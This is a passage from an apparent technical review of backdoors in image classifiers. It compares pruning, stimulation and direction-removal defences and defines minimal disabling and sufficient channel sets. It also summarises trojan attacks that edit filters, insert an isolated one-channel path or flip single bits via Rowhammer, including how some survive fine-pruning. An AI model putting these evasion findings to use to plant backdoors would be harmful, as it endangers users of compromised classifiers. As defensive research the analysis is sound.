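Iwahana and colleagues then compared how well their shift and five earlier rankings recovered the channels with the highest TAC. They report coverage only as curves. Their shift did well at small K on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. Unlearning and recovery was the most stable of the earlier methods, with high coverage at small K on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs but low coverage on Tiny-ImageNet. They conclude that earlier methods, including the two based on unlearning, identify high-TAC channels only to a limited extent.

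This conflicts with the 2024 comparison by Lin and colleagues, where NWC had the best coverage at every K, ahead of unlearning and recovery, perturbation, the Lipschitz score and clean activity. At the largest K, 60% of the neurons, even NWC's coverage can't have been far above the 60% expected by chance, because the chart's coverage axis ends at about 70%.

Agreement between the rankings so far can fairly be called limited, even though NWC and the masks both come from unlearning clean images. The curves don't support an exact rate of agreement that would hold across networks. The two studies use different network designs, and Iwahana and colleagues examine only the last set of features. In each study, the ranking with the best coverage was the one introduced in that study.

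### TAC as the standard

Both studies use high TAC to identify true backdoor channels. Lin and colleagues call it the ground truth, and Iwahana and colleagues call it an oracle for each neuron's contribution to the attack. But TAC is a correlational measure, and a channel can change a lot without affecting the classifier's prediction.

Iwahana and colleagues (2025) pruned channels by their reconstructed TAC, but this did not reliably remove the backdoor. With a pruning ratio of 20% on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was still 46%, ranging from 0.32% for the input-aware attack to 87.60% for LIRA. Fine-tuning the network to resist the shift worked much better, leaving an average ASR of 2.43%.

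Zheng and colleagues' Lipschitz pruning left an average ASR of 29% in the same tests. Most of that came from WaNet, where the pruned network had a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%, so it was probably assigning every image to the same class. Without WaNet, the averages are 15% for Lipschitz pruning and 48% for reconstructed TAC. The comparison is uneven, because Lipschitz pruning works on the whole network, removes a different number of channels and lowered accuracy more against some attacks. It still suggests that a method that matches TAC well in the last layer may not be as good at finding the channels the attack needs. Researchers who planted the trigger can compute the true TAC, and pruning by it would show whether the problem lies in the reconstruction or in TAC itself.

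### Noisy rankings or several disabling sets

Poor agreement could mean that the rankings are noisy, with each including some channels that matter to the backdoor and others that depend on the settings or the choice of clean images. Published results for the same methods vary enough to make this plausible. The table gives the ASR left on CIFAR-10 after pruning.

| Tested by | Unlearn and recover: BadNets | Blended | Perturbation: BadNets | Blended | Lipschitz: BadNets | Blended |
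|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | 0.20% | 0.33% | 0.53% | 0.50% | – | – |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | 0.54% | 1.33% | 1.12% | 0.90% | 1.34% | 1.67% |
| Lin and colleagues | 24.97% | 79.74% | 5.91% | 84.90% | 77.50% | 99.74% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 6.90% | 89.07% | 2.67% | 91.12% | 33.10% | 30.46% |

The first two groups tuned the rival methods to get the best result against each attack, while the other two mostly used recommended settings. For the trigger, Li, Lyu and colleagues blended in random pixels, and the last two groups blended in a picture of Hello Kitty. Lin and colleagues also used a variant of ResNet-18 in which batch normalization comes before the convolution, and they suspect this is why the Lipschitz score failed. A ranking that depends this much on tuning will often differ from other rankings, even if every network has just one set of backdoor channels.

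Poor agreement could also mean that removing any one of several different sets of channels stops the attack. In the earlier example of ten channels that feed the score for "plane", removing any five stops the attack. Two rankings could each pick five channels with none in common, and removing either set would work.

The best evidence for this reading is an experiment by Li, Lyu and colleagues on one BadNets attack. They applied their method to one block (a group of consecutive layers) of the ResNet-18 at a time.

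| Where they pruned | Filters removed | ASR left | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 56 | 9.98% | 73.37% |
| Block 2 | 67 | 9.40% | 88.60% |
| Block 3 | 62 | 9.01% | 93.10% |
| Block 4 | 55 | 6.50% | 93.61% |
| All blocks | 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |

The four single-block sets come from different blocks and share no filters, yet each cut the ASR from 100% to 10% or less. In blocks 3 and 4, clean accuracy hardly changed. Li, Lyu and colleagues read the table as a sign that the attack grows stronger from layer to layer. The results are also consistent with a signal that passes through the blocks in turn and that a defender can interrupt at any of them. The block 1 result is weaker evidence, because the intervention there lowered accuracy by 20 points and may have damaged much besides the backdoor.

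Rankings that pick channels from different layers could therefore have no channels in common and all be right. Iwahana and colleagues measured disagreement within one layer, which a difference in layers can't explain. For rankings to disagree there and all be right, the layer would need spare backdoor channels like those in the ten-channel example.

To separate the two readings, one could run every ranking on the same backdoored network and prune down each list until the ASR falls below, say, 1%. One would then restore the pruned channels one at a time, leaving each one in if the attack stays disabled. Each trimmed set would contain only channels that must be pruned to disable the attack. If the rankings are merely noisy, these sets should converge on the same few channels. If several sets can disable the attack, the trimmed sets will remain different, and pruning any one of them will be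 enough.

The order in which channels are restored can affect which ones remain, so the trimming should be repeated in several orders. Each ranking should also be run twice, with different clean images. If the two runs share only 60% of their top channels, 60% agreement with another ranking is about the most to expect.

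## What switching channels off or on can prove

If switching off any one of several sets of channels disables the same backdoor, "the backdoor channels" has no single meaning, and researchers reporting a count need to specify which kind of set they measured. Simple arithmetic relates the size of the smallest set whose pruning stops the attack to the size of the smallest set of channels that causes it when their activity is artificially raised (stimulation).

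### Two smallest sets

Suppose we have a backdoored network F, a set S of channels in one of its layers, and a collection of clean test images from classes other than the target.

A set of channels S is a disabling set if pruning it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to ε or less and reduces clean accuracy by no more than a stated amount. The number of channels in the smallest disabling set is d.

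A set S of channels in a layer is sufficient if its triggered activity makes the network assign at least a share 1 − ε of the clean images to the target class. The test is to run each clean image through the network while giving the channels in S the maps they would produce if the image had the trigger. The layer's other channels keep their clean values, and the later layers compute as usual. The number of channels in the smallest sufficient set is s.

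The experimenter chooses the limit ε. The condition on clean accuracy excludes sets of channels whose removal stops the attack only because it ruins the network's accuracy on clean images. Both definitions stay within one layer because changing a channel in an early layer also changes every later channel that takes input from it.

Nobody can find d or s by brute force in a large layer, because a layer of 512 channels contains about 288 billion sets of five alone. Pruning methods try only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, so the counts they produce are upper bounds on d.

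### Eight small contributions or one large one

Suppose a trigger activates eight channels that are inactive on clean images, and each adds 2 to the score for "plane". On a clean picture of a truck, "truck" scores 5 higher than "plane". The attack therefore succeeds when the active channels together add more than 5 to the score for "plane".

| Backdoor channels left active | Added to "plane" | Prediction |
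|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | plane |
| 7 | 14 | plane |
| 3 | 6 | plane |
| 2 | 4 | truck |
| 0 | 0 | truck |

Removing any one channel leaves a total of 14, which is still above the threshold of 5, so no single channel is necessary. Three channels are sufficient because they total 6. To stop the attack, a defender must remove at least six of the eight channels. So s, the smallest number of channels sufficient for the attack, is 3, and d, the smallest number a defender must remove to stop it, is 6.

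The same reasoning works for any number of equal contributions. Let n channels each add a, and let the attack need more than T, where T is at least zero and less than na. Then s is the smallest whole number for which s × a exceeds T. The attack survives as long as s channels remain and fails once only s − 1 remain, so the defender has to remove n − (s − 1) of them:

s + d = n + 1

In the example, 3 + 6 = 8 + 1. The rule means that the fewer channels a backdoor needs, the more a defender must remove to stop it. If "truck" led by 1, one channel would be enough to set off the backdoor, and the defender would have to remove all eight. If it led by 15, the attack would need all eight, and removing any one would stop it.

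If a single channel that adds 16 replaces the eight channels, the trigger changes the output by the same amount as before, but s and d are both 1. Someone who looked only at the scores for "plane" and "truck" couldn't tell the two networks apart.

Backdoor channels seldom contribute equally in practice. Let n be the number of backdoor channels, s the smallest number that can carry the attack by themselves, and d the smallest number whose removal stops it. If adding backdoor channels never weakens the attack, s + d is at most n + 1, because no set of s − 1 channels is enough, so removing any n − s + 1 must stop the attack, and removing fewer might too. For example, suppose the attack needs a total above 5, and one channel adds 9 while seven others add 1 each. The large channel is enough by itself, so s is 1. Removing it leaves 7, so the defender must also remove two small channels, which makes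 d 3. The most important channel in the layer is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

### Scoring one channel at a time

In their study of pre-activations, Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor channel by what happens when one removes it alone. They start with a backdoor loss, L_bd, which is the average classification loss (cross-entropy) on triggered images, measured against their correct labels. A working backdoor makes this loss high. The score of channel k in layer l is the fall in the loss when one prunes that channel:

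α(F, l, k) = L_bd(F) − L_bd(F without channel k of layer l)

A channel counts as a backdoor channel if its score exceeds a threshold τ.

In the eight-channel network, "plane" beats "truck" by 11 on a triggered truck. If these are the only two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e¹¹), or about 11. Pruning any one channel reduces the lead to 9 and the loss to about 9, so each channel scores 2, but the network still classifies every triggered truck as a plane. In the network with one large channel, pruning that channel puts "truck" ahead by 5 and reduces the loss to 0.007, so the channel scores about 11. With τ set to 3, the definition counts one backdoor channel in this network and none in the eight-channel network. With τ set to 1, it still counts one in this network but counts all eight in the other.

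Lowering the threshold doesn't always help. Suppose two channels each output 6 when the trigger appears, and the next layer adds them but caps the sum at 6, which a pair of ReLU units can do. Pruning either channel alone leaves the capped sum at 6, so the loss doesn't change and each channel scores exactly zero, even though pruning both stops the attack.

Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one channel passes for some positive τ, and they call this a prerequisite for every pruning defence. The capped pair violates the assumption, yet pruning still works on it, although any search that judges channels individually fails. So while a high score is good evidence that a channel matters to the attack, a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't.

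### Turning up one neuron

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced a backdoor scanner based on stimulation. (This is a different Liu from the one who wrote *Fine-Pruning*.) ABS stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after the nineteenth-century technique of applying a current to part of a brain and watching the effect.

The scanner runs a clean image through the network and picks one neuron. It holds the layer's other neurons at their observed values, varies the chosen neuron's activity and recomputes the later layers. This produces a curve for each class, showing how the class's score depends on that neuron. Calculating the curves exactly took hours for a large network, so the scanner samples points on them, adding more wherever a curve bends.

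For each neuron and class, the scanner measures how far the curve peaks above the original score. It keeps the smallest rise across all clean images from other classes, because a backdoor should work on any picture. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the class that rises most and the runner-up. A neuron that raises "plane" by 40 and "ship" by 38 has a gap of only 2, and probably detects something that planes and ships have in common.

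The scanner then runs a second test on the ten top-ranked neurons. For each, it searches for a trigger that strongly raises the neuron's activation, disturbs the other neurons in its layer as little as possible and changes only a limited part of the image. It applies this trigger to clean images and treats the neuron as compromised if the network then assigns a large share of them to the suspected target class.

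All this depends on the assumption, which Liu and colleagues state openly, that raising one neuron's activation is enough to raise the target class's score. They say that one neuron or a set of them may represent the trigger, but their scanner tests neurons one at a time. They warn that the assumption may fail for more advanced attacks, and that stimulating groups of neurons would enlarge the search enormously. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs to try and about 22 million triples.

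The researchers tested the scanner on 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones, covering seven designs and six datasets. The triggers included coloured patches, faint perturbations and two Instagram filters. For most of the networks they trained themselves, they poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data. The scanner received one clean image per class.

The abstract claims a detection rate above 90% in most cases, but the detailed results instead report how often the reconstructed triggers worked. For backdoored networks, this success rate was at least 90% in all but one case, a traffic-sign detector with a picture of a bomb as its trigger, where it was 77%. For clean networks, the highest rate was 80%, on CIFAR-10. The scanner had only ten CIFAR-10 images, so the gap between 80% and 90% is about one image. However, only two of the 20 clean networks of one CIFAR-10 design reached 80%,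 and most stayed below 65%.

Those high scores arose because, for some clean networks, the scanner produced antler-like patches that made the networks classify pictures as "deer". So a single neuron can help to produce a chosen class on nearly any picture, even in a network that nobody has attacked. A successful stimulation test therefore can't show that an attacker created a unit's effect, though it can show that the unit is enough to produce a class.

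### How many neurons passed

Liu and colleagues also report how many of the ten candidate neurons were compromised, counting those whose triggers came within 5 percentage points of the best one. The table gives averages for some of their backdoored networks. The last column shows the compromised neurons' highest activity under a reconstructed trigger, as a multiple of their activity without it.

| Dataset | Network | Compromised neurons, out of 10 | Activity under the trigger |
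|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 5.3 | 103 times |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 3.1 | 12 times |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 3.7 | 6 times |
| Traffic signs | LeNet | 4.0 | 1.9 times |
| ImageNet | VGG | 2.0 | 247 times |
| Faces | VGG | 8.0 | 27 times |

Across all results, the averages range from 2.0 to 8.0. Liu and colleagues say that a trigger built from any one of these neurons could reliably fool the network.

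If that means each neuron is enough by itself, counting these neurons would give a lower bound on d, whereas pruning gives upper bounds. When a layer has eight individually sufficient neurons, a defender who removes seven leaves the attack working, so d must be at least eight.

There are several problems with reading the numbers this way. The scanner tries only ten neurons, so it would find at most ten even in a network with 50 sufficient neurons. The candidates can come from different layers, and removing an early one may stop a later one from activating. The numbers may also not be counts of whole channels, because the paper extends the exact analysis to convolutional layers by treating each position in each map as a neuron. Finally, the reconstructed trigger may activate other backdoor neurons despite the penalty for disturbing them.

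### Pushing a channel too far

A more basic objection is that stimulation can drive a channel to values it would never reach on a real picture. Liu and colleagues note that a neuron's activity has no known upper limit.

In the eight-channel network, changing the label takes three channels at the levels the trigger produces. If an experimenter raises one channel to three times that level, it adds 6 and the network labels the truck a plane. Each of the eight channels would pass this test on its own, so the experimenter would report that one channel is enough.

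The test is meaningful only if the stimulation is limited. In a ReLU network, each class's score follows a straight line once the stimulation is strong enough. If the stimulation keeps increasing, the class with the steepest line eventually has the highest score, whatever the picture shows. Without a limit, almost any channel in any network would therefore be sufficient for some class.

The scanner guards against this by searching for a trigger, which tests whether an actual image can drive the neuron high enough. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, triggers built from compromised neurons raised the highest class score from −0.43 to 9.17, while those built from candidates that failed the test raised it only from −0.45 to 0.93. But an image that reaches a given level is not necessarily the attacker's image. Researchers who planted the trigger themselves can avoid this problem by using the values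 that the real trigger produces, as the definition of a sufficient set above requires. This is even easier for attackers who build a trojan by hand, because they choose the sufficient channels in advance.

### Keeping 1% and removing 30%

Researchers can also test whether a few neurons are enough to carry a backdoor by switching all the others off. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this in the second-to-last layer of their networks in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They ranked the neurons by how much their activity differed between clean and triggered images. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set the rest to zero.

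They then reversed the test by removing the top-ranked neurons, this time ranking them with a trigger they had reconstructed from the network. They used four networks that had BadNets backdoors and recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs, and faces from two datasets.

| Network | Layer pruned | Neurons removed | ASR afterwards | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Second to last | 30% | Nearly 0% | 5.1 points |
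| Digits; PubFig faces | Second to last | 10% to 30% | 0% | – |
| YouTube faces | Second to last | – | 1.6% | 16.2 points |
| All four | Last convolutional | At most 8% | Below 1% | Below 0.8 points |

Only the last row concerns convolutional channels. For digits, traffic signs and PubFig, the second-to-last layer is fully connected. For the YouTube faces, it has 160 neurons and merges the output of earlier layers, so the top 1% is one or two neurons. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to that layer's small size, which they say forces the backdoor to share neurons with ordinary recognition.

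They attribute the contrast between 1% and 30% to redundancy, meaning that lower-ranked neurons can still trigger the backdoor after the top ones are removed. The rule for equal contributions gives a rough estimate of n, the number of neurons that take part. In a layer of 100 neurons, if one is enough to trigger the backdoor and 30 must be removed to stop it, then n = 1 + 30 − 1 = 30.

But the backdoor channels have less evidence to outweigh in one test than in the other, because setting 99% of a layer to zero also deletes most of the evidence for the correct class. In the eight-channel network, suppose the channels that put "truck" 5 points ahead are in the same layer. Keeping one backdoor channel and zeroing everything else removes that lead, so the remaining 2 points are enough. On an intact clean picture, it would take three backdoor channels. The 1% may therefore understate how many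 neurons the trigger needs in normal operation. Running clean images through the same reduced network would be a useful control, because a network with so little left might favour the target class even without the trigger.

The 30% figure may instead be too high. Wang and colleagues removed neurons in order of their change in activity, so 30% is only an upper bound on the smallest share of that layer whose removal disables the backdoor.

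A disabling set is also specific to a particular trigger. Wang and colleagues studied a face-recognition network with a Trojan attack triggered by a square, and reconstructed a much smaller trigger that also worked. Pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original square still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Testing only the reconstructed trigger would have made the repair look nearly complete.

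### Copying a value in and deleting it

Activation patching sets a channel to the value it takes on another input. It is common in research on language models, where people often treat patching and ablation as two ways of measuring a component's importance. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in a simple model they measure different things.

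In this model, each component adds its own term to a score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. Component i has a level αᵢ(x) on input x and a fixed weight βᵢ. Take an input A with a positive score and an input B with a negative one. Then:

- copying component i from A into B changes B's score by βᵢ × (αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B))
- deleting component i on B changes B's score by −βᵢ × αᵢ(B)

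The effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deleting it depends on how high its activation was before deletion. Neither effect limits how large or small the other can be.

Khemais gives an example that works for two or more identical components. Each component has a weight of 1 and a level of 1 on A and −0.5 on B, and B's score is −1. Copying one component's level from A raises the score from −1 to 0.5, which flips the answer. Deleting one component raises the score from −1 to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Every component therefore passes the patching test and fails the deletion test.

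The theorem's arithmetic also applies to a channel that feeds the score for "plane", although the theorem isn't about backdoors. For a backdoor, the natural interventions to compare are copying the channel's value from a triggered picture into the network's run on a clean one, and pruning the channel when the network runs on a triggered picture. In the three cases that follow, the channel's weight is 1 or −1.

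| Channel | Weight | Level without trigger | Level with trigger | Copying the triggered value into a clean picture | Pruning on a triggered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 1 | 0 | 12 | +12 | −12 |
| Busy | 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 | −12 |
| Suppressed | −1 | 12 | 0 | +12 | 0 |

For the dormant channel, pruning and patching give the same result. For the busy channel, pruning makes it look six times as important to the trigger as patching does, because most of what pruning removes is also present on clean pictures. The suppressed channel normally counts against "plane", and the trigger helps the attack by setting it to zero. Pruning that channel therefore does nothing on a triggered picture, and on a clean picture it would push the network towards the target class, so a search that only switches channels off can't find this part of a backdoor.

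The evidence that trained networks behave like the model is limited. Khemais tested small transformers, not convolutional networks, on artificial recall tasks. In one network, copying a single component flipped 85% of the answers. With the weights edited to remove that component's contribution, the network still answered 57% of the questions correctly.

The model also assumes that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged, but in real networks, later layers recompute their output from what remains. Across 39 deletions, the stronger this interaction was, the worse the simple model tended to predict the result (a rank correlation of −0.83). Khemais first saw a dividing line between good and bad predictions in 14 of those cases, but it disappeared when the other 25 were added. A convolutional classifier has many layers after most of its channels, so the additive arithmetic in the worked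 examples is probably least accurate for changes in early layers.

### One direction across many channels

All these counts rest on the assumption that channels are the right unit to count. A layer with eight channels produces eight numbers at each position, and a trigger might shift all eight by a fixed pattern. That pattern is a direction in eight-dimensional space, so a single number describes how far the activity has moved along it. Counting channels would give eight for such a backdoor, even though it uses only one direction.

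One can switch off a direction without switching off any channel. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the layer's activity, the operation is

a → a − (r·a) r

Suppose the trigger raises all eight channels in the worked example equally. Then r weights the channels equally, and the operation subtracts their average from each one. This removes the trigger's contribution but preserves the differences between channels, which the network can still use for other purposes. Stopping the same attack by pruning would require removing six whole channels, along with any other information they carried.

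Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ran this kind of test on vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and pass information between them. Because they knew the trigger, they could compute a direction for each layer by subtracting the average activity on clean images from the average on triggered ones. They then chose one direction per network and removed it from all the weights that write into the network's main stream of activity.

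| Dataset | Networks | ASR before | ASR after removing one direction | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

The ASR fell below 5% for every attack, including WaNet, except the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. Karayalçin and colleagues also tested sufficiency by adding the direction to the network's activity on clean images. On average, 93.7% of the images went to the target class when they changed the activity for all patches, and 67.6% did when they changed only the summary token, which the network uses to make its final prediction. So one direction came close to being both a disabling set and a sufficient set, which no single channel in the eight-channel example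 could be.

A single direction can also be complex. To change all the patches, Karayalçin and colleagues joined the activity for every patch into one long vector, so a single direction can hold a different pattern for each part of the picture. They think this happens in the early layers with a blended trigger, which looks different in every patch.

It isn't clear how far the result applies to convolutional networks. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that looking for sets of backdoor neurons is less principled in transformers, because features in the residual stream don't have to align with individual neurons. Channels have a special status in a convolutional network because ReLU acts on each one separately. A channel that stays below zero until the trigger appears is a separate switch, and no mixture of other channels has the same property. But a ResNet's shortcuts resemble a transformer's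 residual stream, so trigger signals could spread across channels there too.

Researchers could use an ordinary backdoored ResNet-18 to test whether the channel count overstates how complicated a backdoor is. They would compute the average change that the trigger causes in the 512 channels of the last layer, remove that one direction, and measure how much clean accuracy falls. Separately, they would prune whole channels until the attack success rate (ASR) is equally low, and measure the fall again. If removing the direction lowers clean accuracy much less than pruning does, the channel count has overstated the backdoor's complexity.

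## Trojans built by editing a few neurons or bits

Attackers can also add a backdoor to a trained network by changing some of its weights. They know exactly what they changed, so nobody has to infer it by pruning or stimulation. Each successful attack shows that a change of that size can be enough to give a working classifier a backdoor.

### Fitting the trigger to the network

In ordinary poisoning, the attacker picks the trigger, and training determines which channels detect it. In the attack from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Yingqi Liu et al., 2018), the attacker first chooses neurons inside a trained network, then designs a trigger that excites them strongly, and finally retrains the network so that this excitation leads to the target class. Rakin, He and Fan note in *TBT* (2019) that the attacker generates the images for retraining and so doesn't need the original training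 data.

Even when an attack selects only a few neurons, the retraining can change many other weights, so the backdoor isn't confined to those neurons. Rakin and colleagues repeated part of the attack on VGG-16, a plain convolutional design with 16 main layers, and counted 5,120 changed weights. That equals the number of connections between 512 features and ten classes, so they probably retrained only the final layer, but all of it. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 93.71%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.42% to 88.16%. On house numbers, the ASR was 75.50%, and clean accuracy fell from 99.56% to 75.32%. They retrained on real images instead of generated ones, so the original attack might perform differently.

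### Replacing a few filters

The attack in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* involves no retraining. The researchers first switched off channels one at a time and found that, for about 90% of them, accuracy fell by less than 5%. They then replaced one to three filters in the first convolutional layer with copies of the trigger pattern and altered filters in later layers to pass the signal on. In each fully connected layer, they modified 3% to 10% of the neurons.

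Only one of the convolutional networks, a small house-number classifier, had its filters replaced. It has two convolutional layers with 32 channels each, so three filters are 9% of the first layer. For the other convolutional networks, the researchers used a variant that leaves the filters unchanged, adjusts the trigger until the existing filters respond to it strongly, and edits only the fully connected layers.

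| Network | Dataset | Trigger | Convolutional filters changed? | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | House numbers | Checkerboard | Yes | 89% → 88% | 100% |
| Small CNN | House numbers | Random pattern | Yes | 89% → 86% | 99% |
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | No | 92% → 91% | 97% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Watermark | No | 92% → 92% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet | Faces | Watermark | No | 98% → 99% | 99% |

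In the house-number network, the researchers deliberately chose filters that pruning by clean activity would spare. After fine-pruning, the ASR was still 96% with the checkerboard and 89% with the random pattern, compared with 69% and 80% for networks backdoored by poisoning. On CIFAR-10, where they had edited no filters, fine-pruning reduced the ASR of the handcrafted networks to 81–90%. Unless the fine-tuning step caused this drop, the attack relied partly on convolutional channels that the researchers had not changed.

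### A path one channel wide

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a very narrow network, usually one channel wide, to produce a high output for the trigger and almost none for clean images. They replaced one channel in each layer of the victim classifier with this network, cut its connections to the other channels and linked its output to the target class.

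In VGG-16, such a path occupies 13 of the 4,224 convolutional channels, or 0.3%. Qi and colleagues say it uses less than 0.05% of the network's capacity. Attackers must edit more weights than the path contains, because they also have to isolate it. In a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels and 3-by-3 filters, the path uses nine weights, and attackers set another 9,198 to zero to isolate it.

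The researchers chose the channels to replace without examining the victim's weights. The table gives medians over ten trials.

| Network | Dataset | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 points |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 points |
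| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 points |

These ASRs include images of the target class, so an unmodified CIFAR-10 network already scores about 10%. The medians also don't show some failures. One of the ten ResNet-110 networks fell from 93.33% to 27.88% clean accuracy. ResNet-110 has only 16 to 64 channels per layer, so a single channel is a much larger part of a layer than in VGG-16, and a channel chosen blindly can be one that clean accuracy depends on.

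Because the path is isolated, its channel is the trigger's only intended route through each layer. If the path works as designed, that channel alone is enough to cause the attack, and removing it stops the attack. Then s and d, as defined earlier, are both 1 in every layer, the lowest value either can take.

Fine-pruning still failed to remove the backdoor. Qi and colleagues pruned 95% of the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 and fine-tuned the rest. The ASR fell from 100% to zero in an ordinary poisoned network but rose from 97.75% to 99.03% in the network with the added path. Clean accuracy dropped by about 20 points in both. Qi and colleagues explain that only the path's final output has to stay inactive on clean images, while its channels in the convolutional layers may be active. A backdoor can therefore depend on one channel in a layer and survive the removal of nearly all the others.

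One channel was not always enough. For a trigger that changes the picture's appearance like an Instagram filter, Qi and colleagues widened the path to three channels. On ImageNet, where the unmodified network's accuracy was 73.36%, they had to choose between an ASR of 92.36% with clean accuracy of 63.01% and an ASR of 17.97% with clean accuracy of 70.21%. A trigger meant to work in real photographs took two channels and succeeded on 21 of 28 test photographs.

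These widths apply to a detector that works independently of the rest of the network. A backdoor learned by poisoning can use the network's existing edge and colour detectors, so it might need fewer channels of its own, or it might involve many more channels that also have other functions.

### Flipping bits

Bit-flip trojans target a network that is already in use, by changing the copy of its weights in the computer's memory. The usual method is Rowhammer, which accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

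Rakin and colleagues introduced the first such backdoor, Targeted Bit Trojan. They used quantized networks that store each weight as an 8-bit integer. Their attack changes some of the weights that connect the last layer's features to the target class and uses a trigger designed to excite those features. In *ProFlip*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) searched for the most damaging bits one step at a time and needed to change far fewer. They also found that the final layer isn't always the best one to attack.

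In 2025, two attacks reduced the number of flipped bits to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented OneFlip, which works on full-precision networks with 32-bit weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) presented SoleFlip, which works on quantized networks.

| Attack | Network | Dataset | Bits flipped | ASR | Clean accuracy |
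|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 91.93% | 91.9% → 82.28% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 413 | 93.23% | 91.9% → 89.09% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | – (150 weights) | 99.98% | 69.14% afterwards |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | – (150 weights) | 93.15% | 91.42% → 86.34% |
| Targeted Bit Trojan | VGG-16 | House numbers | – (150 weights) | 73.81% | 99.56% → 73.87% |
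| ProFlip | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 12 | Over 94% | – |
| ProFlip | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 15 | Over 94% | – |
| OneFlip | Several (average) | Four datasets | 1 | 99.6% | 0.06% loss |
| SoleFlip | Several (average) | Three datasets | 1 | 98.9% | 0.0% loss |

In their abstract, Rakin and colleagues highlight the version of the attack that flips 84 of 88 million bits. That version lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points, and limiting the loss to about three points takes 413 flips. The averages in the last two rows include both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

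The number of flips also depends on how much the attack relies on the trigger. Targeted Bit Trojan's usual patch on CIFAR-10 covers 100 pixels (9.76% of the image), compared with nine for the checkerboard in the running example. When Rakin and colleagues enlarged the patch from 64 to 121 pixels, the number of flips barely changed, from 645 to 627, but clean accuracy after the attack rose from 77.24% to 90.56%. For one target class, moving the patch from the bottom right to the top left raised the ASR from 80.82% to 96.41%.

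A trigger optimised in this way may fool the network before any bits are flipped. Chen and colleagues even design theirs to push the unmodified network towards the target class. A fair measure of the flips' contribution is therefore how much they raise ASR over the same trigger on the unmodified network. Without that comparison, a count of 12 flips may leave out how much of the attack's success comes from the trigger alone.

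Flipping chosen bits in real memory is also harder than these counts assume. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer, their positions differ from device to device, and hammering can flip other bits by accident. A single accidental flip can change a 32-bit weight by orders of magnitude and ruin the network. These limits make the attacks harder to carry out, but they don't change the conclusion about networks, because the backdoor works once the right bit has changed.

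### One changed weight, many channels

Li, Meng and colleagues illustrate their attack with a single final-layer weight that links one feature to the target class. The bit flip changes the weight from 0.75 to 1.5, and the trigger raises the feature from 0.1 to 10. The feature's contribution to the target class's score is the weight multiplied by the feature's value.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
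|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| After the flip | 0.15 | 15 |

The flip doubles the contribution, while the trigger multiplies it by 100 because the unedited layers turn the trigger into a high feature value. On clean images, the flip adds only 0.075, which helps explain why accuracy hardly changes.

The number of edited weights is a poor guide to how many channels take part. Suppose ten channels in the previous layer respond to the trigger, and each adds 1 to the feature. Suppose also that "truck" would lead "plane" by 8 points without the feature's contribution. Before the flip, the trigger adds 7.5 points to "plane", which is too few to change the prediction from "truck". The flip raises this to 15 points, which changes the prediction to "plane".

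The attacker has edited one weight, and the attack needs one channel in the last layer. In the previous layer, which the attacker did not edit, ten channels respond to the trigger. Any six of them are enough for the attack (s = 6), because together they add 9 points. A defender who prunes that layer must remove five of them to stop the attack (d = 5).

An ordinary BadNets attack can show the opposite pattern, changing many weights but needing few channels. Rakin and colleagues count all 11 million weights of their VGG-16 as changed by BadNets, because BadNets trains the whole network on poisoned data. Yet Zheng and colleagues disabled BadNets in a ResNet-18 by removing two channels. Although the architectures differ, the comparison shows that the number of changed weights can't be used to measure how many channels an attack needs.

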